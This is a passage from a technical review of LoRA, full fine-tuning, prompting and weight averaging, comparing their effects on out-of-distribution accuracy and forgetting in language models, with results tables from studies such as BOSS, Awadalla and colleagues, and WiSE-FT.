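with probability at least 1 − 4exp(−(ε² − ε³)r/4). This guarantee needs a fairly high rank. For any rank below 38, the formula gives a probability of zero or less whatever the value of ε, so it guarantees nothing, and many LoRA runs use ranks of 8 or 16. At rank 256 with ε = 0.5, the probability is above 99.8%.

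If the scale factor is small, LoRA moves the features in the same direction as full fine-tuning, but less far. Tomihari and Sato conclude that with suitable settings the two should train similarly. In practice, LoRA does work best at about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, but the scale factor may not be the reason, because the usual optimiser, Adam, rescales every step.

The match is only approximate for unfamiliar inputs. When x and xᵢ have no overlap, full fine-tuning leaves the features of x unchanged, but under LoRA the compressed versions of x and xᵢ usually overlap a little by chance, so the features of x move. They typically move about a quarter as far as those of an equally long training input at rank 16, and about a sixteenth as far at rank 256. By this measure, LoRA protects unfamiliar inputs slightly less well than full fine-tuning does, relative to how much each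 method changes familiar ones.

In Tomihari and Sato's measurements on RoBERTa, LoRA reduced the movement of out-of-distribution features more than that of in-distribution ones, so the scaling-down wasn't uniform there either. A real network has many nonlinear layers and trains for thousands of steps, during which A also changes, so the proof describes the first steps better than the finished model.

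### Learning less and forgetting less

The standard study of LoRA and forgetting is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024). They trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or a much smaller set of questions with answers. They measured learning with programming problems and school mathematics, and forgetting with the average score on three tests of common sense and basic science.

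| Training data | New skill, full | New skill, LoRA | General tests, full | General tests, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, questions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics, questions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The LoRA scores are for rank 256, except the 50.9, which is for rank 64. The new-skill scores are the best each method reached, and the general scores can come from a different point in training.

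On code, LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning, partly because it learned less, as Biderman and colleagues acknowledge. A model that changes less will trivially forget less, so it is more informative to compare models that have learned equally well. For code questions, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the programming problems and still forgot less. For mathematics, full fine-tuning offered the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting.

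LoRA learns more at higher ranks but also forgets more. After four passes through the code questions, it solved 35.8% of the programming problems at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64. Two other ways of restraining the model, weight decay (which shrinks the weights during training) and dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network), left forgetting about as high as in ordinary full fine-tuning.

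Biderman and colleagues also examined the total change that full fine-tuning made to each weight matrix. Capturing 90% of that change would require a rank 10 to 100 times higher than LoRA normally uses. LoRA's lower rank might explain why it learned less from raw text. But adding small random noise to a matrix also produces a high-rank change, so a large part of what full fine-tuning changed may not be useful.

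LoRA doesn't always learn less than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared the two on newer Llama and Qwen models, using the best learning rate for each method. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided it was applied to all the layers and not just attention. It fell behind when the dataset was too large for its rank, and in some cases when the batch size was large. The experiments didn't test how much the models forgot.

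A model trained with LoRA may forget as much as a fully fine-tuned one if it learns as much. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B was taught new facts from four question sets. The fully fine-tuned model learned to answer 549 questions and forgot 703, while the model trained with LoRA at rank 16 learned 551 and forgot 705. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also reports a substantial drop in earlier abilities with ordinary LoRA. Penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for those abilities recovered about four points.

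Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* that full fine-tuning has a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting than LoRA. Biderman and colleagues had compared each method at the learning rate that was best for learning, whereas Liu and colleagues compared models from a range of learning rates and several points in training. When full fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining, they found, for every LoRA model, a fully fine-tuned model that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. When they kept only the learning rate that was best for learning, they reproduced Biderman and colleagues' result.

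This is good evidence that LoRA's advantage depends on the learning rate, but it leaves out the important case of code on a model as large as Llama-2-7B. Their Llama-2-7B experiment used mathematics questions, where Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning preferable. They tested code, where LoRA had looked better, only on GPT-2 small, which is more than fifty times smaller. In that test, they measured forgetting as the rise in the model's error on pretraining text.

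### New directions in the weights

Two fine-tuned models can be equally accurate but have changed in different ways. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) studied these changes with the *singular value decomposition*, which breaks a weight matrix into components. Each component maps one input direction to one output direction, scaled by a number called its singular value.

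After full fine-tuning, the strongest components of the weight matrix closely resembled those of the pretrained matrix, but after LoRA, some were nearly at right angles to every pretrained component. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these *intruder dimensions*. In Llama-2-7B they appeared at ranks up to at least 256. At rank 2,048, a LoRA model trained on mathematics had none and looked much like a fully fine-tuned one. The intruder dimensions at lower ranks are hard to reconcile with the idea that low-rank LoRA is only a gentler version of full fine-tuning. But the kernel result describes how outputs change at first, so it doesn't rule out a different structure in the weights later.

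One experiment tested whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting by weakening the strongest one in each matrix of the finished model. In a Llama-2-7B trained on mathematics with LoRA, reducing these dimensions to 30% of their strength cut forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening ordinary components of similar strength made forgetting worse. Because this experiment changes the components directly, it is stronger evidence than the finding that models with more intruder dimensions forget more.

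But intruder dimensions can't explain why full fine-tuning forgets more than LoRA, because fully fine-tuned models have almost none. On six classification tasks, RoBERTa-base reached about the same accuracy with both methods, but full fine-tuning did more damage to its ability to predict missing words. Shuttleworth and colleagues conclude that LoRA forgets less because of the method itself, not just because it learns poorly. On MNLI, however, LoRA at high learning rates forgot more than their fully fine-tuned model, with similar accuracy. They varied the learning rate for LoRA but compared it with a single fully fine-tuned model, so the objection from Liu and colleagues applies here too.

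Results conflict when models are trained on successive tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task. The model lost earlier abilities faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and the lowest ranks did worst. Each task added its own intruder dimensions.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT-base. Over five runs, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. Yet the fully fine-tuned model finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so the LoRA model must have learned the tasks less well in the first place. The two studies also measured forgetting differently. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a new head for each task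 before every test, so they measured what the features could still support, not whether an old head still worked.

### LoRA on new languages and new kinds of prompt

*Donors and Recipients* (Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues, 2025) measured how training on a task in one language affects performance on the same task in others. They fine-tuned nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with LoRA, each time on one of four multiple-choice benchmarks in one of 11 languages, then tested each resulting model on all the other combinations of benchmark and language.

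When models were tested on the same benchmark in a different language, which is an out-of-distribution test, scores averaged 1.25 points higher than before fine-tuning. They fell by a point or more in 7.1% of cases. Most of the average gain came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where scores rose by 3.9 points. On the other three benchmarks, the average change was between −0.03 and +0.69 points. Scores also rose slightly on average when models were tested on a different benchmark to measure forgetting.

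For a smaller set of three models, two benchmarks and three training languages, they repeated the experiment with full fine-tuning. The changes in score under the two methods had a correlation of about 0.83 and differed by only 0.04 points on average, with LoRA very slightly lower. This looks like strong support for the view that LoRA and full fine-tuning do much the same thing, but it has several weaknesses:

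- The two methods moved the score in the same direction in only about 67% of cases. Many of the changes were small, and one point is only four questions on a 400-question test, so some of the disagreement is probably noise.
- Each model trained on fewer than 300 examples, which may be too few for the methods to diverge.
- Both methods used the same learning rate, although LoRA normally needs a much higher one, so at least one of them probably had an unsuitable setting.
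- The comparison pools new languages with new tasks. A difference in OOD accuracy could cancel out an opposite difference in forgetting.

In the same set of models, a higher rank improved average OOD accuracy but made the results less predictable. Raising the rank from 8 to 128 increased the average gain on new languages from 0.85 to 2.17 points, but it also increased the share of cases where accuracy fell by a point or more from 5.0% to 19.4%.

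Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, compared the methods on deciding whether a user's prompt to a chatbot is safe, a task where unfamiliar inputs matter in practice. They trained an encoder and a text-generating decoder, each with 400 million weights and the same pretraining data. The training prompts came from the Aegis 2.0 dataset, and the OOD prompts came from three others. WildJailbreak contains synthetic prompts, half of them disguised to get past safety filters. ToxicChat contains prompts from real users, and OR-Bench consists mainly of harmless prompts that look harmful.

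In the table, LoRA comes first in each pair and full fine-tuning second. The first three columns of scores show *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on safe prompts and on unsafe ones, for which chance is 50%. In the last column, lower is better. Most of the figures are averages over 15 runs, and those in the bottom row over nine:

| Model and output | Aegis (ID) | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged as unsafe |
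|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, new head | 82.6 / 84.6 | 63.8 / 69.6 | 79.1 / 82.4 | 37.9 / 27.1 |
| Decoder, new head | 78.0 / 80.8 | 54.5 / 56.5 | 75.4 / 77.1 | 61.7 / 53.3 |
| Decoder, written verdict | 78.7 / 81.3 | 55.7 / 57.7 | 76.8 / 77.8 | 66.0 / 45.7 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | 82.7 / 82.6 | 69.0 / 68.7 | 84.5 / 86.3 | 29.1 / 34.2 |

Full fine-tuning had the higher OOD accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons on WildJailbreak and ToxicChat. By contrast, RoBERTa did better with LoRA on all three OOD sets in BOSS. The OR-Bench figures are less reliable because the share of harmless prompts that a model flagged varied between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 18 percentage points.

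However, those runs used learning rates from earlier work, and LoRA's was too high. When Alderete and colleagues used the same search to choose both rates on the encoder, LoRA scored 84.4% on Aegis and full fine-tuning scored 84.1%. The rerun measured only ID accuracy, so it doesn't show whether LoRA's OOD deficit also disappeared.

Changing what the decoder was trained to write mattered more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Training it to add a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised accuracy on WildJailbreak by 13 points with LoRA and 11 with full fine-tuning, even though the reason comes too late to affect the verdict.

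The experiment also bears on the feature distortion theory, which predicts that a new head should be less robust than the pretrained output layer. With full fine-tuning, the decoder scored 56.5% on WildJailbreak with a new head and 57.7% when it used the original layer to write its verdict. On ToxicChat the scores were 77.1% and 77.8%. The differences are in the predicted direction but small. The WildJailbreak difference may understate the effect, because the decoder read only the first 128 tokens of each prompt when it wrote its verdict, compared with 256 when it had a new head.

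## Does any advantage remain when models of equal in-distribution accuracy are compared?

Among question-answering models with the same in-distribution score, adapters, prefix tuning and LoRA show no clear advantage over full fine-tuning. Zero-shot prompting and in-context learning do show an advantage, but their in-distribution scores are usually lower. In the largest study, the best in-context model was no more accurate on out-of-distribution questions than the best fully fine-tuned model. Comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning on a single model have given mixed results, but fine-tuning often does as well or better.

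### A line through the fully fine-tuned models

Awadalla and colleagues gathered over 350 models, ranging from 11 million to 175 billion weights. They included encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, text-to-text models such as T5, and text generators such as GPT-2 and Meta's OPT. The training examples and the ID test came from SQuAD. The 15 OOD sets were the four SquadShifts sets and 11 from MRQA.

The study included two ways of changing all of a model's weights. The first adds a *span-prediction head*, a new layer that scores each token of the passage as a possible start or end of the answer. The second, *prompt fine-tuning*, trains the model to write the answer through its existing output layer. (Prompt tuning is a different method, which freezes the model.) Some models were trained on all of SQuAD and others on 16 to 1,024 examples. The study also covered two kinds of adapter, prefix tuning,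 LoRA, two training methods meant to increase robustness, zero-shot prompting, and in-context learning with one or four SQuAD examples in the prompt.

They then plotted each model's F1 score on SQuAD against its average F1 on the other 15 sets, using the logit scale, and fitted a line to the fully fine-tuned models. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line. Encoders, text-to-text models and text generators all lay on the same line when they used a span-prediction head, so the type of network made no visible difference. However, the three types had different pretraining data, which could have affected the comparison.

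### Methods on the line

Adapters, prefix tuning and LoRA were not noticeably more or less robust than full fine-tuning, either in models with a span-prediction head or in models that wrote out their answers. Awadalla and colleagues judged this from plotted points rather than a statistical test, so they could have missed a difference of about a point. But they saw no sign of the larger benefit that researchers had expected from freezing the pretrained weights.

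The two methods designed for robustness, FreeLB and RXF, did no better. FreeLB makes small worst-case changes to the word vectors during training. RXF adds random noise to the vectors and penalises the model if its output changes.

Yuan and colleagues found slightly stronger evidence for FreeLB on BOSS. In question answering, it raised the SQuAD score by 0.4 points and the average of the three OOD scores by 1.1. Its largest gain was on AdvCivil, a set of online comments altered to fool a toxicity classifier, where accuracy rose from 57.5% to 63.6%. But accuracy on the ID test, which uses ordinary comments, fell from 87.2% to 85.6%. Across the models Yuan and colleagues trained, accuracy on AdvCivil tended to fall as ID accuracy rose, so FreeLB may have gained there partly because it learned the original task less well.

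### Methods above the line

Zero-shot and in-context models did much better on the other 15 datasets than one would expect from a fully fine-tuned model with the same SQuAD score.

The best fully fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, and about the same on the out-of-distribution sets. The in-context model's advantage in effective robustness therefore comes entirely from its lower SQuAD score. Some of the fine-tuned model's extra points may come from conventions peculiar to SQuAD, such as how many words its annotators usually marked as the answer. A model can learn these conventions from about 88,000 training examples but hardly from one or four in its prompt, and they would help little on other data. If so, the distance between the two models on the plot reflects what fine-tuning gained on SQuAD more than what it lost on other data. The plot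 can't show whether this is right, because the two points belong to different models.

Awadalla and colleagues cut each test passage to 200 tokens to save space in the prompt, which probably hurt in-context learning's performance. Most SQuAD passages are shorter than that, but NewsQA articles and SearchQA results can run to several hundred words, so the cut must have removed some answers. With whole passages, in-context learning might have been even further above the line.

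Models fine-tuned with prompts were more robust than models fine-tuned with an added span-prediction head. This agrees with the feature distortion theory, which attributes much of the damage to training a new head. Awadalla and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that a model which keeps using its existing weights to generate answers also keeps some of its zero-shot robustness.

The benefit of prompt fine-tuning may be limited to small training sets. Awadalla and colleagues list prompt fine-tuning as an exception to the main trend only in its few-shot form. In their 2022 study of models at equal ID performance, Liu and colleagues compared prompt-based and standard fine-tuning of BERT-base on different amounts of data. Prompt-based fine-tuning gave better average robustness with few examples, but the difference had essentially disappeared by about 1,000 examples for natural language inference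 and 130 for sentiment analysis. For models trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, it did not improve robustness even with few examples.

More training examples also lowered effective robustness in two text generators, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B. With few examples, these two were more robust than the other few-shot models, but their advantage shrank as the training set grew from 16 examples to 1,024. Awadalla and colleagues interpret this as overspecialisation to SQuAD. But effective robustness can fall while OOD accuracy rises, as Andreassen and colleagues found in image models, so the decline alone is not a reason to train on less data.

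### Exceptions and limits

Results on some of the 15 test sets differ from the average. On the SquadShifts set of new Wikipedia articles, all models scored nearly as well as on SQuAD, so there was little to gain from a more robust method. On DROP, fine-tuned models improved much faster once they had passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD. On SearchQA, most zero-shot and in-context models had no advantage, apart from GPT-J and the 175-billion-weight version of OPT. The shortened passages may be one reason for the in-context results.

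All the training used SQuAD, and models trained on another source might follow a different line. Each fully fine-tuned model was also trained only once. This probably matters little, since six runs of RoBERTa-large with different head initializations and data orders had nearly the same average robustness.

The shortage of large fine-tuned models is more serious. GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo were the only few-shot fine-tuned models with over a billion parameters, so Awadalla and colleagues could not tell whether size or architecture made them more robust. The in-context models had up to 175 billion parameters, so the robustness gap between prompting and fine-tuning may partly come from differences between the models used.

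### Prompt tuning on six of the same test sets

These results seem to conflict with those of Lester and colleagues, who trained T5 on SQuAD and found that prompt tuning beat full fine-tuning by an average of 2.0 points on six MRQA datasets. All six are among the 15 that Awadalla and colleagues used. Lester and colleagues compared raw OOD scores for one model, whereas the larger study measured where groups of models lie relative to a trend.

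Still, the difference in measure explains less than one might expect. The two methods nearly tied on SQuAD, so the trend would predict nearly equal OOD scores for them, and any gap in their raw OOD scores is also a gap in effective robustness.

The number of test sets matters more. Prompt tuning's average lead came entirely from TextbookQA. If the two methods tied on the nine sets that Lester and colleagues did not use, the lead over all 15 would shrink to 0.8 points, which would be very hard to see among 350 plotted models. Prompt tuning can therefore have a real advantage on textbook questions while parameter-efficient methods as a group stay on the line. The two studies also don't strictly contradict each other, because Awadalla and colleagues tested prefix tuning, adapters and LoRA but not prompt tuning.

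Raw OOD scores are the right measure for someone choosing a model for actual use, because they show which of the available models is most accurate on the text it will have to handle. Effective robustness is useful to researchers who want to know whether a method changes the usual relation between ID and OOD accuracy, but a model can score well on it by being poor at the original task.

The trend is still useful to someone who has no labelled OOD data. Among models adapted by the same method, the one with the best ID score is usually a sensible choice. But ID scores are a poor guide for choosing between a fine-tuned model and a prompted one, since a gap of over 10 points on SQuAD corresponded to no gap on the other sets.

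A small labelled sample of the new text can help a great deal in ranking models by OOD accuracy. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, saved copies of a 13-billion-weight OPT model at different points in fine-tuning and measured their OOD accuracy. Accuracy on 50 examples correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the whole test set, but the copies differed widely in accuracy, which makes them easy to rank. At an accuracy of 50%, a sample of 50 has a standard error of about 7 points, so it would not reliably detect an advantage of two points.

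### Prompting and fine-tuning on BOSS

Yuan and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on all five BOSS tasks. Each figure below is the average score over a task's three OOD sets. The fine-tuned model learned from the full ID training set, and the in-context models got a few examples from it:

| Task | T5-3B, zero-shot | T5-3B, fine-tuned | LLaMA-7B, in-context | text-davinci-003, in-context |
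|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 35.2 | 58.7 | 52.3 | 73.7 |
| Toxic comments | 53.6 | 64.8 | 47.8 | 68.3 |
| Inference | 39.0 | 51.9 | 30.3 | 53.2 |
| Name recognition | 0.0 | 46.6 | 0.6 | 48.5 |
| Question answering | 17.9 | 52.9 | 41.8 | 60.6 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that large language models with in-context learning should be preferred for OOD data. The last column supports this conclusion, although DeBERTa, a fine-tuned text encoder, scored higher on named entity recognition, at 54.2.

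But text-davinci-003 is probably far larger than T5-3B, so its lead may have little to do with in-context learning. LLaMA-7B also has more than twice as many weights as T5-3B. With examples in its prompt, it did worse than the fine-tuned T5-3B on 12 of the 15 OOD sets. For T5-3B itself, fine-tuning beat zero-shot prompting on 13 of the 15. Adding examples to T5-3B's prompt made no difference on the classification tasks and made question answering worse.

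T5-3B scored higher zero-shot than fine-tuned on two datasets, but neither exception is very convincing. On ContractNLI, which asks whether statements follow from a contract, the zero-shot model scored 46.29% and the fine-tuned one 44.57%. T0-3B, a related model, also scored 46.29%, which suggests that both gave the same answer to every question. On AdvCivil, which tests toxicity detection, the zero-shot model scored 75.9% and the fine-tuned one 60.8%. But the zero-shot model was right on only 21.0% of ordinary comments, which is far below chance and would be expected if it called nearly everything toxic.

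Yuan and colleagues tested text-davinci-003 on ten OOD sets, with prompt examples drawn either from the ID data or from the OOD set's own training data. The model did better with the ID examples on seven of the ten. On tweets, for instance, it scored 68.9% after seeing Amazon reviews and 65.1% after seeing other tweets. The model may be learning the form of the task from the examples and relying on pretraining for its knowledge of tweets.

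Yuan and colleagues warn that the large models may have seen the out-of-distribution test sets during pretraining, which would inflate their scores. They also chose those sets in a way that may favour prompting.

### The same model and the same examples

Earlier claims that in-context learning is more robust than fine-tuning came mostly from comparisons between models of very different sizes. Mosbach and colleagues compared the two methods using the same OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and the same number of examples, usually 16. They point out that Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned no model with more than 1.5 billion parameters.

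The models learned natural language inference from MNLI or a smaller dataset, RTE. The OOD test, HANS, contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, such as "the judge was paid by the actor" and "the judge paid the actor". A model that treats shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other will often be wrong.

In models with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuning was more accurate on HANS than in-context learning by 12 points with RTE examples and 9 points with MNLI examples. At 13 billion parameters, it led by 11 and 8 points. In smaller models, the two methods differed by no more than about three points, mainly because neither did much better than guessing. But when a prompted 30-billion-parameter model was compared with a fine-tuned 125-million-parameter model, the prompted model led by 11 points with RTE examples and 7 with MNLI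 examples.

Mosbach and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning does better than in-context learning at 30 billion weights. This conclusion seems to depend on how they chose the *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved during training. Their plots show the checkpoints with the best OOD accuracy, which nobody could identify without labelled OOD data. When they chose checkpoints by ID accuracy, in-context learning was two points ahead on RTE, and the two methods tied on MNLI.

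When the RTE test was repeated on five Pythia models, again with checkpoints chosen by ID accuracy, fine-tuning was ahead of in-context learning by 2 to 8 points at four of the sizes and level at the other. These results make it unlikely that fine-tuning is inherently less robust. But HANS tests for one known shortcut, not for a change of topic or source, and 16 examples are far fewer than people normally use for fine-tuning.

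Two of their findings match what Awadalla and colleagues found on a different task. With 16 RTE examples, fine-tuning through a prompt did better overall than fine-tuning with a new head, and LoRA performed about as well as changing every weight. Their larger models also became more accurate on HANS with more training data. This doesn't contradict the fall in effective robustness of GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, because effective robustness is measured against the performance predicted from a model's SQuAD score, and a better score raises that prediction.

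Avoiding the ID training data also doesn't guarantee robustness. Liu and colleagues expected zero-shot BERT-base to be especially robust because it couldn't have learned patterns specific to the training set. But on inference and sentiment analysis, its average OOD scores were on or below the trend for prompt-based fine-tuning. BERT therefore didn't show the zero-shot advantage that large models showed in question answering.

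### New facts and artificial languages

In-context learning has a much clearer advantage when a model has to draw conclusions from new facts. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt. In one test, the training sentences named a fictional celebrity before describing them, and the model had to match a description to the right name. The model was almost always right with the sentences in its prompt, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong because it tended to choose names that had come at the end of a sentence in training, whatever the description.

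The gap between in-context learning and fine-tuning was smaller in a richer invented world, which had 110 categories of animals and objects and used nonsense words in place of real ones. There the fine-tuned model reversed some relations correctly, perhaps because other facts in the training text supported the same conclusion. When the only training fact about a category was the larger group it belonged to, in-context learning had hardly any advantage.

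Lampinen and colleagues largely solved the problem by changing the training text. They had the model write down inferences from the data in its prompt, added these to the fine-tuning set and trained again. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as in-context learning, and in many cases better. This suggests that the original failure came from how narrowly the training text presented the facts, not from changing the weights as such. The experiments changed the questions rather than the source of the text, so they do not measure OOD accuracy on an existing task.

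In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) used artificial languages to rule out help from pretraining data. They wrote grammars that generate strings of symbols, such as digits, and taught them to 18 open models of up to 13 billion weights, either by full fine-tuning or through examples in the prompt. They tested whether a model had learned a grammar by checking whether it gave a correct string a higher probability than a copy with one symbol added, removed or replaced.

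Fine-tuning usually did better on new strings from the same grammar. With enough examples, typically about 512, every fine-tuned model could separate correct from incorrect strings almost perfectly. The out-of-distribution test changed between one and five of the grammar's rules, so that a group of digits might end in 3 2 instead of 2 3. On this test, the two methods performed about equally, and did well only when a single rule had changed.

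Ghosh and colleagues found no difference on OOD languages, but this result is hard to interpret. Nothing in the training strings indicates which rules will change, so even a model that learned the original grammar perfectly would have no way to adjust. The result also gives little support to their advice to prefer in-context learning on these languages.

Ghosh and colleagues got a different result on ordinary text. On MNLI, fine-tuning was better than in-context learning both within a genre and across genres. They see this as evidence that the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data is too blurred in such datasets. The shift between MNLI's genres is certainly mild, but it is closer to what a deployed classifier faces than a change in an artificial grammar is.

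They also criticise Awadalla and colleagues for fine-tuning for only two to five passes through the data. This objection seems weak for the full SQuAD set, where two passes cover about 175,000 examples and the resulting models had the best SQuAD scores in the study. Longer training might have raised those scores slightly, but there is no particular reason to think it would have moved the models above the trend.

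### Recent applications

Fine-tuning seems to help on OOD data when the original model does the task badly, and to help less, or do harm, when it already does the task well. T5-3B on BOSS is an example of the first case. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) reports another, in which three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights were tested on six Italian medical datasets that they had not trained on. The adapted models did better than the originals with four examples in the prompt, although the gains were considerably smaller than on ID data. Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, still did better than the adapted models when given four examples and no fine-tuning.

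Comparing models by accuracy alone can hide a benefit of fine-tuning. In *When Rubrics Change* (2026), a study of essay scoring under changed marking criteria, Llama 3.1 8B had similar accuracy with and without fine-tuning, but its F1 score was substantially higher after fine-tuning. The original model had given most essays one of a few common grades and so missed the rarer grades.

Results for a larger model suggest the opposite. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested Latxa 70B, a model developed for Basque, on grading the answers of other language models. Fine-tuning on data from another domain slightly improved its agreement with reference grades for qualities such as conciseness and readability, but reduced it on most other criteria, including factuality. The zero-shot model was more reliable where grading required knowledge or reasoning.

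Fine-tuning on small training sets can be particularly risky. *MoVa* (2025), a paper on detecting moral values in text, reports that fine-tuning on 50 or 300 examples often made language models worse on new domains than prompting alone. With 30,000 examples, fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini improved most scores, but a carefully designed prompt was still best in 12 of 20 comparisons. The results with small training sets contradict a general rule that fewer examples are safer because they change the model less.

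None of these four studies was designed to test whether the original model's skill determines the effect of fine-tuning, and they differ in many other ways, including how far the new data is from the training data. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) criticises the usual division into ID and OOD because it hides how quickly the benefit of training fades as that distance grows.

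## Can averaging the tuned weights with the original ones restore robustness?

In image models, averaging the weights of a fine-tuned classifier with those of the original model can restore robustness lost in fine-tuning, with little or no loss of accuracy on familiar kinds of images. For language models, nearly all the evidence is about forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning. Averaging usually recovers some of those abilities but often weakens the new skill. Very few studies have tested whether it makes a language model more accurate at its fine-tuned task on text from a new source, and their results are not encouraging.

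### The method

Weight interpolation takes place after ordinary fine-tuning and needs no further training. Every weight in the network becomes a weighted average of its values before and after:

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ(pretrained) + α·θ(fine-tuned)

Setting α = 0 gives the pretrained model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.30, α = 0.5 sets it to 0.25. The result is a single network the same size as either original, so it takes no more compute to run.

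Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, named the method WiSE-FT and tested it mainly on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP can classify pictures without any training on the task, by comparing each one with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on five other sets of pictures, including sketches, sculptures and photographs that an older network had got wrong:

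| CLIP model | ImageNet (ID) | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Averaged, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.6 points and lowered it on the shifted sets by 4.8. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights produced a model that was more accurate than either one on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. Wortsman and colleagues report that the averaged model outperformed earlier methods by 4 to 6 points under shift and 1.6 points on ImageNet. It outperformed their own fully fine-tuned model by 8.3 points under shift and 0.6 points on ImageNet.

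They recommend α = 0.5 for anyone who knows nothing about the new data. Using the test results to pick the best α would have raised the average on the shifted sets only from 76.9 to 77.4. The best value varies, though. For another image model, they highlight α = 0.8, which gained 2.2 points under shift and stayed within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned model on ImageNet.

The usual alternative is to try values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of, say, 0.1, and keep the one that scores best on held-out data. This takes little compute, because each value needs only an evaluation and no new training run. But if the held-out data are Amazon reviews, the chosen α may not be the best one for tweets.

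### Why an average of two networks can work

If fine-tuning changes only the head, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. With features g(x), a pretrained head v₀ and a tuned head v₁,

[(1 − α)v₀ + αv₁]ᵀg(x) = (1 − α)·v₀ᵀg(x) + α·v₁ᵀg(x)

Suppose the original model scores "positive" 3 points above "negative" for some tweet, while the tuned model scores "negative" 1 point above "positive". At α = 0.5, the average scores "positive" higher by 1 point, which matches the more confident model's answer. Averaging therefore helps if each model is more confident on the kind of input it handles better.

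Wortsman and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was more confident on most of the shifted sets, while the model with a tuned head was more confident on ImageNet. Averaging the two heads raised accuracy on the shifted sets from 72.6% to 75.9% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%.

When fine-tuning changes every layer, this argument no longer holds, because the layers multiply one another. The small network from the feature distortion theory shows what can happen. It has one feature, and its prediction for the training example is v × b₁, which should equal 1:

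- Starting from a head of 0, training ends at v ≈ 0.884 and b₁ ≈ 1.132. Starting from a head of 1, it ends at v ≈ 1.132 and b₁ ≈ 0.884. Averaging the two runs gives 1.008 × 1.008 ≈ 1.02, which is almost exactly right.
- Starting from a head of −1, training ends at v ≈ −1.132 and b₁ ≈ −0.884, whose product is also 1. Averaging this run with the one that started from 1 gives v = 0 and b₁ = 0, so the network predicts 0.

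All three runs fit the training example perfectly, but only some pairs have a good average. Two models are *linearly connected* if the loss stays low at every point on the straight line between their weights. The rise in between is called a barrier, and its height is

max over α of { L(θ(α)) − [(1 − α)·L(θ₀) + α·L(θ₁)] }

where L is the loss and θ₀ and θ₁ are the two sets of weights. In the example, with squared error as the loss, the barrier between the runs that started from 1 and −1 has a height of 1.

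Averaging the weights of two large networks trained from different random starts usually produces a model that does no better than guessing, because the loss rises sharply between them. Image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are usually connected by a straight line of low loss, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy also stayed high along the line from CLIP to its fine-tuned version. Low loss on ImageNet along this line doesn't by itself explain why models near the middle do better on sketches, and Wortsman and colleagues leave the relation between the two findings as an open problem.

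### When the original model can't do the task

A BERT-type classifier gets a new, random head for each task, so at α = 0 it performs at about chance level. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024) states more generally that WiSE-FT applies only to models with zero-shot abilities. One can still average BERT's original and tuned weights, but the original model has no ability at the task.

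Averaging the weights may also disrupt what the model has learned. Tomihari and Sato found that, on one task, full fine-tuning barely changed RoBERTa's randomly initialized head and instead changed the features to fit it. Moving the weights halfway back to their pretrained values could undo much of that change.

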